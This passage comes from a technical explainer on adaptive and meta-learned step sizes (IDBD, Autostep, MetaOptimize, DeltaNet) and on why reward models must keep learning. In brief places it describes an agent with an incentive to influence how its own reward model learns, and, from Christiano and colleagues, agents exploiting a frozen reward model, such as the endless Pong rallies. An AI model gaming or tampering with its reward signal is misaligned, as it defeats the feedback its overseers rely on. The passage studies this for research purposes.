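where $\nabla V$ is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights. For a linear critic with inputs 1 and 2 and $\eta = 0.5$, the step size is $0.5/5 = 0.1$. If the inputs shrink to 0.1 and 0.2, the step size rises to 10, and the update still removes half the error (treating the target as fixed). According to the abstract, the resulting algorithms often perform on par with methods that store and reuse experience.

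This step size can rise a hundredfold, but only in response to the size of the gradient. It doesn't depend on past errors, so it treats noise and real change alike, as a constant step size does. This means it cannot freeze or average noise away. Sharifnassab and colleagues also warn that making the step size depend on the current sample changes the average update. They consider this mostly harmless for a critic because it mainly changes how fast the critic learns about different states. For a policy, it can give some actions more weight than others, which changes the direction of learning.

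| Method | What raises a step size | Can it stay frozen? |
|---|---|---|
| TIDBD | Successive one-step errors that push a weight the same way | Yes, as in Javed's example |
| SwiftTD | Errors that a larger step would have reduced, measured against the $\lambda$-return | Less likely, but slow below $10^{-8}$ |
| AdaGain | Evidence that larger steps would make later updates smaller | For a long time, if the step size is tiny |
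| Intentional TD | A smaller gradient | No, since each update removes a fixed share |
| ObGD | Only a loosening of the cap, up to a preset maximum | Only if the preset maximum is tiny |

### When the slow component speeds up

A critic normally learns alongside a policy, and the two-timescale guarantee requires the slow component's step size to vanish relative to the fast one's. Let $a$ be the slow step size, $b$ the fast one and $e$ the size of a steady error in the slow component. The slow component moves by $ae$ per step, and the fast one trails its moving target by about

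$$\frac{a}{b}\,e .$$

With $a = 0.0001$, $b = 0.01$ and $e = 1$, the lag is 0.01. If the slow component reopens and its step size $a$ rises to 0.01, the lag becomes 1, as large as the error that caused the reopening. The two step sizes are then equal, so the timescales are no longer separated when the slow component is changing fastest.

In the standard actor-critic design, the critic is the fast component, so raising its step sizes widens the separation between its timescale and the policy's. The risk arises when the policy hardly changes for a while, because an IDBD-type rule then shrinks the critic's step sizes, perhaps below the policy's. When the policy starts moving again, the critic's errors become systematic and its step sizes recover, but the policy relies on outdated values until they do. If the critic is the slow component, as in the reversed design of Bhatnagar and colleagues,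 raising its step sizes breaks the separation.

Making both components adaptive does not necessarily restore the gap. By the random-walk formula given earlier, the best step size for tracking a target that drifts by 0.1 per step under unit noise is 0.095. If the slow component speeds up tenfold, raising the drift to 1, the fast component's best step size rises only 6.5 times, to 0.618. The fast component cannot keep up indefinitely, because an effective step size above 1 overshoots. Its faster movement may also make the slow component's errors more systematic, which would further increase the slow component's step size.

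The convergence results of Konda and Tsitsiklis do not cover critics with error-driven step sizes, because those step sizes are random and sometimes rise. Repeated reopening also conflicts with the second Robbins-Monro condition, which requires the squares of the step sizes to have a finite sum. For example, the squares of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to about 1.64, and any sequence with that sum can contain at most 164 steps of 0.1 or more. If a component keeps reopening to 0.1, its sum of squares will eventually exceed any finite bound, so unlimited reopening is incompatible with the classical guarantee of convergence.

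A weaker option is to cap the slow step size at a fixed fraction of the fast one. This keeps the two timescales apart, but it also limits how fast the slow component can correct a mistake. If the fast step size is 0.1 and the slow one is capped at a twentieth of that, the slow component needs at least 139 updates to close half of a gap, compared with 7 at a step size of 0.1.

The TIDBD and SwiftTD experiments do not test any of this, because their critics learned from fixed policies or recorded data. Vitchutripop and colleagues trained a policy and a critic together, but with optimisers that only cap the step size.

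## How are step sizes learned by meta-gradient in deep networks?

IDBD, Autostep and SwiftTD rely on formulas for linear learners, in which each weight affects the prediction only through its own input. In a deep network, a change to one layer also changes what the layers above it receive, so those formulas don't hold. Meta-gradient descent still works in any network whose updates are differentiable, because a later loss can be differentiated with respect to the step size.

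### The general recipe

*Meta-learning*, a guide for the optimisation library Optax, illustrates the method with a model learning the rule $y = 10x$ from noisy data. An inner loop makes several ordinary updates to the model. An outer loop then measures the updated model's performance and adjusts the inner loop's step size.

The simplest case has one inner update. Let $f_t$ be the loss on the $t$th batch of data and $g_t$ its gradient at the current weights $w_t$. The gradient points towards higher loss, so the update subtracts it:

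$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\,g_t .$$

The next batch gives the loss $f_{t+1}(w_{t+1})$. The step size affects this loss only through the new weights, and the derivative of those weights with respect to $\alpha$ is $-g_t$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,f_{t+1}(w_{t+1}) = -\,g_{t+1}\cdot g_t .$$

As in the earlier one-weight calculation, the meta-gradient is minus the product of successive gradients. With many weights, this is a dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. If the two gradients are (2, 1) and (1.5, −0.5), the dot product is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, so a slightly larger step would have reduced the second loss. If each weight has its own step size, the terms 3 and −0.5 stay separate, so the first step size should rise and the second should fall. A shared step size depends on their sum, so it can move in the opposite direction from the one some weights' terms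 indicate.

Over several updates, the step size also affects each later gradient, because the gradient depends on where the weights already are. The derivative of the weights then follows its own update:

$$\frac{dw_{t+1}}{d\alpha} = (I - \alpha H_t)\,\frac{dw_t}{d\alpha} - g_t ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_t$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. One shared step size needs only one such derivative per weight, but separate step sizes need far too many, so practical methods approximate the calculation, as IDBD does.

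The later loss should be measured on new data. If a linear learner measures it on the example it just used for the update, the two gradients agree whenever the effective step size is below 1, even if the error was pure noise. The step size therefore keeps rising until each update fits its own example exactly. On a new example with independent noise, the noise in the two gradients agrees only half the time.

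### Stochastic meta-descent and hypergradient descent

Nicol Schraudolph's stochastic meta-descent (SMD), published in 1999 in *Local Gain Adaptation in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended IDBD to multi-layer networks. It keeps IDBD's trace $h$ but updates it with the Hessian:

$$h \leftarrow \lambda h - \alpha\,(g + \lambda H h) .$$

Here $\alpha$ multiplies each entry by that weight's step size, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old effects fade. As in IDBD, a step size rises when the latest data push its weight in the direction it has been moving. For a linear learner, setting $\lambda = 1$ and keeping only each weight's effect on itself turns this formula into IDBD's.

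SMD uses the Hessian only through the product $Hh$, so it doesn't have to build the full matrix, which would have a trillion entries for a million weights. A method that Barak Pearlmutter published in 1994 computes this product with about as much computation as another gradient. The product can be noisy because each batch gives a different estimate of the Hessian. SMD limits how far a single update can shrink a step size, so one extreme example cannot reduce it to almost zero.

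Hypergradient descent avoids the Hessian by looking only one update ahead. Baydin, Cornish and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent*, used the one-step formula directly:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + \theta\,g_t\cdot g_{t-1} .$$

Hypergradient descent requires one extra dot product and a stored copy of the previous gradient. Baydin and colleagues applied it to plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum and Adam, and reported that it reduced the need to tune the initial step size. It is the delta-delta rule with one step size for the whole network, so it has the same noisy products and sensitivity to scale. The limit that Yao proved for a single learned step size also applies. Because the method optimizes the step size over only one update, it also has short-horizon bias, a tendency to choose step sizes that are too small for good long-term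 progress.

The same derivative can tune more than the step size. *MADA* (2024) describes a family of optimisers with adjustable settings and uses hypergradient descent to tune those settings, and so change the optimiser, during training. In tests on training and fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model, MADA improved on Adam's validation performance by more than other popular optimisers did.

### MetaOptimize

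Sharifnassab, Salehkaleybar and Sutton (2024), in *MetaOptimize*, returned to the long-term effects that hypergradient descent ignores. Their objective is a discounted sum of all future losses:

$$F_t = (1-\gamma)\sum_{\tau>t}\gamma^{\,\tau-t-1} f_\tau(w_\tau).$$

With $\gamma = 0$, only the next loss counts, and the method reduces to hypergradient descent if both the weights and the step size use plain gradient descent. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a loss a thousand updates later counts about 37% as much.

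A learner cannot compute this objective when it chooses a step size, because the losses lie in the future. MetaOptimize waits until each loss arrives and then credits it to the earlier step sizes that influenced it. The effect of Monday's step size on Friday's loss, for example, contributes to Friday's change in the step size. Eligibility traces use the same device to assign a late reward to earlier predictions. For a single step size $\alpha = e^\beta$, the update is

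$$\beta \leftarrow \beta - \theta\,h\cdot\nabla f_t(w_t),$$

where the trace $h$ adds up the discounted effects of past values of $\beta$ on the current weights.

The exact trace includes an effect that earlier methods omit. A change in today's step size alters the weights, which alters tomorrow's gradient, which alters the next change in the step size. Sharifnassab and colleagues argue that tracking this chain speeds up adaptation while the step size is moving steadily in one direction and steadies it near its best value. But the full calculation requires very large matrices and third derivatives of the loss, so they made three approximations:

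- The "2×2" approximation ignores how the trace itself responds to changes in the weights and step sizes, which removes the third derivatives.
- The "L-approximation" also ignores how changes in the weights affect the next step-size update. IDBD and the 2018 meta-gradient method of Xu, van Hasselt and Silver are special cases of it.
- The Hessian-free version drops the remaining second derivatives too, so the trace needs only a few operations per weight.

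The experiments used the Hessian-free version. Without momentum or weight decay, its trace is simply

$$h \leftarrow \gamma h + \Delta w ,$$

where $\Delta w$ is the latest weight change. This works because a slightly larger $\beta$ increases the current weight change in proportion, so the change itself is the derivative. The step size rises when the latest data push the weights further in the direction they have already moved.

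This approximation could prevent reopening. The experiments used $\gamma = 1$ by default, which makes $h$ the net change from the starting weights if there is no weight decay. Suppose a weight has moved from 0 to 5 and its step size has shrunk to 0.00001 when the target drops to 2. Every error now pushes the weight down, but $h$ is still about +5, so the rule shrinks the step size further. If $\beta$ falls by 0.001 per update, the remaining step sizes add up to about 0.01, and the weight closes only about 1% of the gap. If the target had risen to 8 instead, the step size would have grown. With $\gamma = 0.999$, old movement fades from $h$ over roughly a thousand updates, after which errors in either direction can raise the step size.

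#### Cost and results

Sharifnassab and colleagues started the step sizes 10 to 100 times below the range of good fixed values and did not tune them further. They updated the step sizes using Adam or Lion, an optimiser that uses only the signs of averaged gradients, always with a meta-step size of 0.001, so each update changed $\beta$ by about 0.001. A thousand such changes in the same direction multiply or divide a step size by about 2.7, and ten thousand change it by a factor of more than 20,000.

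Each of the four tested versions of MetaOptimize beat its own base optimiser with a well-tuned fixed step size when training ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Starting from step sizes several orders of magnitude too small made little difference. The learned step sizes often rose early and fell later, like hand-designed schedules.

MetaOptimize also compared well with fixed step sizes and other automatic methods on ImageNet, a much larger image set. Giving different blocks of layers their own step sizes did not help there, although it had worked on CIFAR-10. The third test trained a language model with 15 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic stories for small children. MetaOptimize beat every alternative except a well-tuned hand-designed schedule, which stayed ahead for the 30,000 updates compared.

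The table shows the overhead per update relative to AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The other methods in the table also adjust step sizes automatically. gdtuo does this by applying hypergradient descent to the optimiser itself.

| Method | ImageNet, extra time | ImageNet, extra memory | TinyStories, extra time | TinyStories, extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaOptimize | 44% | 33% | 13% | 0% |
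| Prodigy | 42% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| Mechanic | 42% | 88% | 9% | 0% |
| gdtuo | 85% | 64% | 150% | 21% |

An extra 44% per update may still add less than repeating a whole training run with several fixed step sizes would. In the abstract of the conference version, Sharifnassab, Salehkaleybar and Sutton (2025) describe performance as comparable to the best hand-crafted schedules.

*MetaOptimize* also claims, in a lay summary, that the method adapts better to changing environments. The 2024 experiments don't support that claim, because they all used fixed datasets, and the paper leaves continual learning to future work. The experiments show that meta-gradients can raise a step size that starts too small in a deep network, but not that meta-gradients can raise one again when something the network has learned becomes wrong. Values of $\gamma$ from 0.999 to 1 made little difference on fixed data,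 but that might not hold when a target reverses.

### The choice of outer loss

The loss that adjusts the step size is called the outer loss, and it can differ from the loss that trains the weights. IDBD uses the same loss for both, and Degris and colleagues present this as its main advantage over RMSProp and Adam.

In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) used meta-gradients to adjust the discount and the bootstrapping setting $\lambda$, which determine the targets an agent learns from. The inner loss used these adjustable settings, while the outer loss used a fixed discount and different experience. Without the fixed discount, a learner might reduce its error by making the target easier. For example, if a reward arrives ten steps from now, a discount of 0 makes the current target 0, and a critic that always predicts 0 has no error until the reward arrives.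 The method achieved state-of-the-art performance at the time across 57 Atari games.

For a reward model, the choice of outer loss can determine whether a step size rises or falls. Suppose a model with one weight gives an answer a score of 5 and trains on ordinary ratings, and the outer loss is evaluated after one small update. The table shows how strongly each of three outer objectives pushes the step size up or down, with positive numbers meaning up.

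| Outer objective | Ordinary raters keep giving 3 | Ordinary raters keep giving 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next ordinary rating | +4 | +4 |
| Maximise the reward model's own score | −2 | +2 |
| Predict a trusted panel's rating, which is 4 | +2 | −2 |

In the first row, the ordinary raters' errors are both −2 or both +2, so their product is positive. The step size rises whenever the ratings consistently differ from the model's predictions in the same direction, whether or not the raters are right.

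In the second row, the outer objective is the agent's return as measured by the reward model. The step size then shrinks for ratings that would lower the score and grows for ratings that would raise it. A reward model that scores an answer too highly would therefore stop learning when it receives the ratings that should correct it. This objective also gives the agent an incentive to influence how its own reward model learns.

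With a trusted panel, the step size rises only when ordinary ratings move the score towards the panel's judgement. This protection depends on having enough reliable judgements and keeping them out of the ordinary training data. If the panel makes the same mistake as the raters, the meta-gradient will still increase the step size.

An external measure of success can also serve as the outer objective. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) trained a component that gave an agent extra rewards. The agent learned from both these and the environment's reward, but the meta-gradient adjusted the component to increase only the environment's reward. This improved performance in most but not all of the tested domains. The method worked because the game score or simulator already measured success. Engineers often train a reward model on human feedback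 because they have no such measure, so they cannot use the agent's true return as the outer objective.

### Learned step sizes inside sequence models

Some language models apply a delta rule while they read. A standard transformer stores information about every earlier token (a word or part of a word) and consults all of it at each new token, so its memory use grows with the text. The DeltaNet family instead stores associations in a matrix $S$ of fixed size. Each token produces a key $k_t$, which acts as an address, and a value $v_t$, which is the content to store there. The matrix's current answer for that key is $S_{t-1}k_t$, and the update corrects the difference:

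$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}, \qquad \beta_t = \mathrm{sigmoid}(u\cdot x_t).$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the step size itself, whereas in IDBD $\beta$ is its logarithm. It is computed from $x_t$, the layer's representation of the current token, using trained weights $u$. As $\beta_t$ goes from 0 to 1, the update goes from leaving the stored value unchanged to replacing it. Since keys usually have length 1, $\beta_t$ is also the effective step size. The sigmoid keeps it between 0 and 1, so the update cannot overshoot.

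Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber introduced this form of the delta rule in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021). Gradient descent trains $u$ with the rest of the network by differentiating the loss on later tokens through the matrix updates. This is meta-gradient learning with next-token prediction as the outer loss. After training, $u$ stays fixed and the model no longer computes a meta-gradient. A large $\beta_t$ then means the token resembles situations in which a large update helped during training.

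The step size also has no running value that can decay. It can be 0 for 10,000 tokens and 0.9 for the next, so the memory does not freeze the way an IDBD weight can. But a run of errors can raise $\beta_t$ only if the errors affect the token's representation, which in higher layers also reflects earlier text, and if the model learned in training to respond to such cases.

*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced test-time training layers, which replace the matrix with a small model that takes gradient steps as it processes the input. These layers also learn an input-dependent step size. With a linear inner model, one example per update and no other additions, the result is the delta rule above. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) used a deeper network as the memory and added input-dependent momentum and weight decay. It reported that the model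 could handle contexts of more than two million tokens and beat its baselines at finding facts hidden in long texts. *Titans Revisited* (2025), a smaller independent reimplementation, found that the full model did not always beat established baselines, but the memory component consistently improved on attention alone.

Forgetting seems to matter as well as the step size. In *Gated Delta Networks*, Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2025) let each token also shrink the whole matrix by a learned fraction. They trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each and measured their perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The gated version scored 16.4 and DeltaNet 17.7. Mamba2, which has the forgetting step but not the delta rule, scored 16.6, so on this measure most of the improvement came from forgetting.

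Larger models now use these layers. Moonshot AI released Kimi Linear in 2025 with 48 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. It has three layers with a gated delta rule for every layer of full attention. Moonshot AI reported that it outperformed a full-attention model trained with the same recipe and generated text up to six times faster with a context of a million tokens. These comparisons are between whole architectures, so they do not show how much the learned step size contributes.

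Overshooting, which Autostep prevents, can be useful here. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2025) allowed the step size $\beta_t$ to reach 2. Suppose a model has to report whether it has seen an odd or even number of 1s. It stores +1 and, at each 1, updates towards 0 with a step size of 2. The stored number becomes −1, then +1, then −1 again, so its sign records the answer. With step sizes of at most 1, the number could shrink but never change sign. Grazzi and colleagues found that the wider range let DeltaNet solve this task and training remained stable with 1.3 billion weights.

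A model normally loses what it learns through the delta rule during a sequence when that sequence ends. It discards $S$, or resets its small inner network, and starts the next sequence from the same trained values. The weights that produce the keys, values and step sizes do not change. Engineers can save $S$ and reload it later, but they need a separate training step to make the change part of the trained model. A reward model built from such layers could adapt to corrections within one conversation, but without a saved state it would repeat the original mistake in the next.

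## How quickly does a nearly frozen component reopen?

A nearly frozen weight may need anywhere from a few hundred to tens of millions of updates to start learning again. The time depends mainly on how small its step size has become and on the rule that adjusts it. Few experiments have measured this directly, so the times below for IDBD, Autostep and minimum step sizes are calculated from the update rules, not taken from published results. Unless stated otherwise, they assume one weight with an input of 1 and a noiseless target that jumps by 1 and then stays constant.

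### IDBD

IDBD multiplies each error by the trace, the fading sum of a weight's recent changes, and moves the logarithm of the step size by the meta-step size $\theta$ times that product. Just after the jump the weight hardly moves, so the error stays at about 1. Each update adds about $\alpha_0$, the starting step size, to the trace, which is therefore about $\alpha_0 t$ after $t$ updates. Adding up the resulting changes gives

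$$\ln\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_0} \approx \frac{\theta\,\alpha_0\,t^2}{2}.$$

The step size has grown by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, when this reaches 1:

$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\theta\,\alpha_0}} .$$

Growth then speeds up, because a larger step size builds the trace faster. The third column of the table accounts for this speedup and for the shrinking error. The last column shows how long the weight would take if its step size never changed. The meta-step size is 0.01.

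| Starting step size | Updates to grow by a factor of $e$ | Updates to close half the gap | The same with a fixed step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 1,400 | 2,300 | 6,900 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 14,000 | 23,000 | 690,000 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 14 million | 22 million | 690 billion |

A step size a hundred times smaller takes only ten times as long to reopen, but 22 million updates is still far too many for a component that learns from human ratings. If an input is active in only one example out of a hundred, reopening also takes a hundred times as long, because only the examples that contain the input count.

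The step size levels off at about $\alpha_0 + \theta/4$, or 0.0025 in the lower two rows, because the error has gone by then. It does not return to its value before the freeze. The earlier four-line example is consistent with this, since the step size rose from 0.1 to 0.125 with a meta-step size of 0.1. The formula also agrees with Javed's experiment, in which a variant of TIDBD reopened a weight from $10^{-10}$ with a meta-step size of 1. That weight should have needed roughly 220,000 visits to its state, well within his five million steps.

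A nearly frozen component needs ten times as many updates to reopen when the error is 0.1 as when it is 1, because the error enters the product twice, once directly and once through the trace. A meta-step size tuned to large errors early in training may therefore be far too small for the smaller errors that come later.

Independent noise has little effect on how long reopening takes. Suppose the errors average 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Starting from $10^{-4}$, the weight needs about 14,000 updates to reopen. Over those updates, the average error adds up to 1,400, while the noise typically adds up to about 120.

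All of this assumes that the trace starts near zero. If the weight was recently moving the other way, the first errors lower the step size until the trace changes sign, and it may never do so. While the fading is negligible, the step size follows

$$\alpha = \alpha_0 + \frac{\theta}{2}\,(h^2 - h_0^2),$$

where $h_0$ is the old trace. If $h_0$ opposes the new errors and exceeds $\sqrt{2\alpha_0/\theta}$ in size, the step size shrinks towards zero before $h$ can cross over. For a step size of $10^{-6}$ the limit is about 0.014. Larger errors don't help, because they speed up the collapse as much as they speed up the turn. Noise of standard deviation 1 leaves a trace of only about 0.0007, so a weight that froze gradually is fairly safe. A weight whose step size something cut suddenly, in the middle of a long move, is not.

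A step size of exactly zero never recovers, since IDBD can only multiply it. Rounding can also prevent a very small step size from recovering. If a program stores the logarithm of $10^{-12}$, about −27.6, as an ordinary 32-bit number, the neighbouring values it can represent are about 0.0000019 apart. With errors of 1 and a meta-step size of 0.01, the changes to the logarithm never exceed about 0.0000003, because the trace also stops growing when its own additions become too small to register. Rounding would erase these changes, so the component would never reopen, even after the 14 million updates given in the table.

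### Autostep

Autostep divides the product of error and trace by a running record of that product's size, so its step sizes grow by at most about 1% per update at the usual meta-step size of 0.01. If the record is empty, the growing trace sets a new maximum at each update, and the step size grows by the full 1%. The step size then needs only about 1,800 updates to grow from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-4}$.

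A component that froze during training still has a record from before it froze. Suppose its weight learned the value 1 from a starting error of 1. The product peaked at about 0.18 during that learning, and the record kept the peak. In Mahmood's algorithm, the record then shrinks at each update by the fraction $\lambda\alpha x^2$. With $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, a step size of $10^{-6}$ and $x = 1$, that fraction is one part in ten billion, so the record takes about seven billion updates to fall by half. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.01 reduces this to 70 million updates, which is still too slow to help in practice.

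With the record stuck at $v$, the time to grow by a factor of $e$ becomes

$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2v}{\theta\,\alpha_0}} .$$

For $v = 0.18$ this gives 600 updates from a step size of $10^{-4}$, 6,000 from $10^{-6}$ and 6 million from $10^{-12}$. That is a little over twice as fast as IDBD with the same meta-step size, and smaller step sizes slow both methods in the same way. A single extreme example that multiplied the record by a thousand would raise the 6,000 updates to about 190,000, and this slowdown could still apply years after the example.

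Because of the factor $\alpha x^2$, the record lasts longest when the weight is closest to frozen. An engineer could clear the record by hand, but only after noticing the problem.

Mahmood tried initial step sizes from $10^{-9}$ upwards, and Autostep came close to its best results on all the tasks only when the initial step size was above about 0.01. The overshoot bound almost immediately corrects a step size that is too large, but there is no comparable correction for one that is too small. These learners also started with empty records, so a weight that had learned, frozen and then become wrong would probably do worse.

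### A minimum step size

The simplest protection is a minimum step size, or floor, which limits the reopening time in advance. With IDBD, a meta-step size of 0.01 and a floor of $10^{-4}$, a steady error of 1 raises the step size by a factor of $e$ within about 1,400 updates, provided the old trace doesn't counteract the increase. Even if the step size doesn't adapt at all, the weight closes half the gap in 6,900 updates. For methods that can only lower their step size, such as AlphaBound, only a floor keeps learning possible.

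A step-size floor causes only small fluctuations in the estimate of a single weight. If the noise is independent, a floor of $10^{-4}$ keeps the estimate fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.7% of the noise's. With a floor of $10^{-6}$, this falls to about 0.07%.

A step-size floor is a much bigger problem in a large model, because the effective step size adds up over the weights. With a million inputs of variance 1, all at a floor of $10^{-4}$, the effective step size is 100, and the delta rule becomes unstable above about 2. The floor would have to be around $10^{-7}$, which gives 0.1, and a single weight at that floor would need about 45,000 updates to grow by a factor of $e$. A floor also interferes with Autostep's overshoot bound, which divides every step size. The division can push step sizes below the floor, and raising them back to it can violate the bound.

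The bigger a component is, the lower its step-size floor must be and the more slowly each weight reopens. Giving a higher floor to only a few weights, such as those in the last layer, avoids most of the problem, but someone must decide beforehand which weights may turn out to be wrong.

### Short-horizon bias

IDBD and Autostep reopen a nearly frozen component slowly because their traces are small. Some meta-gradient methods have a different problem, a bias toward small step sizes. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) traced this bias to outer losses measured only a few updates ahead.

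They studied a noisy quadratic, a loss simple enough to analyse exactly. Each weight $w_i$ has a target of 0, a curvature $c_i$ that sets how steeply the loss rises as the weight moves away, and noise of variance $s_i^2$ in the apparent position of the target. The expected loss is

$$\tfrac12 \sum_i c_i\,\big(\mathbb E[w_i^2] + s_i^2\big).$$

All the weights share one step size. Reducing it dampens fluctuations in the high-curvature weights, so the loss drops immediately. It also slows progress in the low-curvature weights, but that shows up only much later.

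Suppose two weights have curvatures 1 and 0.01. The steep one is already right, but its target has noise of variance 1. The gentle one has no noise and is wrong by 10. The step size that minimises the expected loss after one update is about 0.01, at which the gentle weight would take about 7,000 updates to close half its gap. At a step size of 0.5, it would take 140. Over those 140 updates, the gentle weight's share of the loss would fall from 0.5 to 0.125, while the steep weight's fluctuations would add at most 0.17. Lowering the step size afterwards would remove the fluctuations. A method that optimises only one step ahead doesn't account for these later gains, so it keeps the step size low even though the gentle weight's error is large and entirely systematic.

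Wu and colleagues compared three schedules on a problem with 1,000 weights and 250 updates, tuning momentum along with the step size. The greedy schedule, which minimised the loss one update ahead, ended with a loss of 63.86. The best fixed setting ended at 42.19, and a schedule optimised for the final loss ended at 4.25. This last schedule kept the step size high for about 50 updates, during which the loss from the steepest directions hardly fell, and then reduced the step size.

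The bias needs both noise and unequal curvatures. Without noise the greedy schedule matched the optimised one. With a single weight it is also optimal, and the best step size is

$$\alpha = \frac{A}{c\,(A+s^2)},$$

where $A$ is the expected squared distance from the target. For $c = 1$ and $s^2 = 1$ this is the Kalman gain again, so the one-weight calculations above could not have revealed the problem.

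It also appears in real networks. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Wu and colleagues fitted decay schedules for horizons between 100 and 20,000 updates. The 100-update schedule did better at first, but after 20,000 updates its training loss was more than a thousand times that of the longest-horizon schedule. The differences in classification error were smaller. They also adapted the step size during training by looking five updates ahead, on MNIST and on the CIFAR-10 images. Wherever the step size started, it quickly dropped to a very small value and learning became very slow. When they removed the noise by using the same batch for all five updates, the step sizes instead became so large that training was unstable.

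These experiments deliberately optimised the short-horizon objective thoroughly, with 100 meta-updates for every 10 ordinary ones, to isolate the objective from the quirks of a particular optimiser. A less thorough method might do better by accident, as Wu and colleagues noticed in some early trials, but it would be strange to rely on that.

IDBD is probably less exposed to this problem because it has two protections that hypergradient descent with one shared step size lacks. It gives each weight its own step size, so noise in one weight need not hold back another, and its trace covers more past updates as the step size shrinks.

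Wu and colleagues suggested evening out the curvatures or reducing the noise, for instance with larger batches. Later work has mostly tried to lengthen the horizon. MetaOptimize, described earlier, traces each loss back to step sizes used long before. Persistent evolution strategies (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) estimate the meta-gradient from short stretches of training, but carry a correction from each stretch to the next so that splitting the run introduces no bias. *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) runs the learner ahead and uses the result as a target for the earlier updates. None of these methods was designed for a component that has frozen on a mistake, and a longer horizon also prolongs the influence of old evidence.

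### Loss of plasticity

A deep network can also stop learning when its step size is adequate, a problem called loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated it in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained networks on long sequences of tasks, such as telling apart one pair of ImageNet classes after another. With standard methods, the networks gradually got worse at learning new tasks, eventually doing no better than a shallow network. In the 2023 preprint, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear classifier.

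One cause is dead units, which output zero for every example. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. If a unit's weights drift so far that this happens on every example, the gradient for its incoming weights is zero and no step size can change them. An adaptive rule never raises the step size in this case, because the product of error and trace is also zero. Dohare and colleagues observed more dead units as training went on, along with growing weights and less varied activity within the layers. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small fraction of the least useful units to new random values.

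In 2025, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that resetting individual weights worked in a wider range of networks, including small ones, than resetting whole units did. Lewandowski and colleagues, also in 2025, instead penalised each layer for moving too far from the mathematical properties that make a new network easy to train.

Experiments by Ramesh and colleagues on relabelled characters show that a good step size may achieve little by itself. Over 2,000 rounds of shuffled labels, plain gradient descent with its best step size averaged 25.8% accuracy, and Adam averaged 11.9%. With a fixed weight decay on the last layer, plain gradient descent reached roughly 80%, probably because the decay cleared away old associations between features and labels that had built up there. Ramesh and colleagues did not test whether the hidden layers had also lost plasticity, but features that support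 80% accuracy can't have been badly degraded.

The same experiments come closest to testing reopening in a deep network, although a decay fraction had to recover, not a step size. The two are comparable because FADE, like IDBD, changes the logarithm of a small number through a trace proportional to that number. Ramesh and colleagues trained the network with Adam and started the decay near $10^{-5}$, which was far too low. With the decay fixed at that value, accuracy averaged 26.9%. With adaptation, accuracy ended above 70% but averaged at most 52.1% over the whole run, so the decay remained too low for much of the five million training examples.

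Forgetting also does harm if part of what the network has learned is still correct. In another version, 24 of the 47 classes kept their labels throughout. Plain gradient descent averaged 73.5% without decay and 69.4% with uniform decay on every layer. FADE, which can decay some last-layer weights more than others, reached 84.1%.

### When a larger step size restores learning

A larger step size helps only if the weight receives a gradient, so it cannot help weights attached to dead units or to inputs that never occur. The network's features must also distinguish the cases it gets wrong. If a reward model's hidden layers represent a careful answer and a merely confident one identically, the last layer will give both the same score at any step size.

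The error also has to last long enough for the frozen weight's step size to grow, and in a model with many weights it often doesn't. Suppose two inputs are always active together. One weight has a step size of 0.1 and the other is nearly frozen at $10^{-4}$. When the target jumps by 1, the fast weight removes almost all of the error within about 50 updates. With a meta-step size of 0.01, the frozen weight's step size rises by only about 0.005% in that time. The prediction is then right as long as the two inputs stay together. If one is later active without the other, the error returns because the frozen weight has barely changed, and its step size has to start growing again from about $10^{-4}$.

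## Why would a learned reward model need to reopen?

A reward model trained on people's choices between two answers learns scores that predict those choices. The standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the scores $R(A)$ and $R(B)$ into the probability that the person prefers A:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{R(B)-R(A)}} .$$

If the scores are 3 and 1, $P$ is about 0.88. The error is the person's choice (1 for A, 0 for B) minus $P$, so it is 0.12 if the person picks A and −0.88 if they pick B. In a linear reward model, each weight moves by its step size times this error times the difference between the two answers' inputs, which is the delta rule again. A reward model can therefore freeze like any other component, and it needs to reopen if its scores later become wrong.

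### What a policy does to a fixed reward model

As a policy learns from a reward model, it changes the behaviour that the model has to score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained the two together in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Contractors compared short clips of an agent playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot, while the agent learned to maximise the predicted reward. In one variation with simulated raters, the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The agents did poorly. As their behaviour changed, they reached situations that the early clips did not cover, and the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies.

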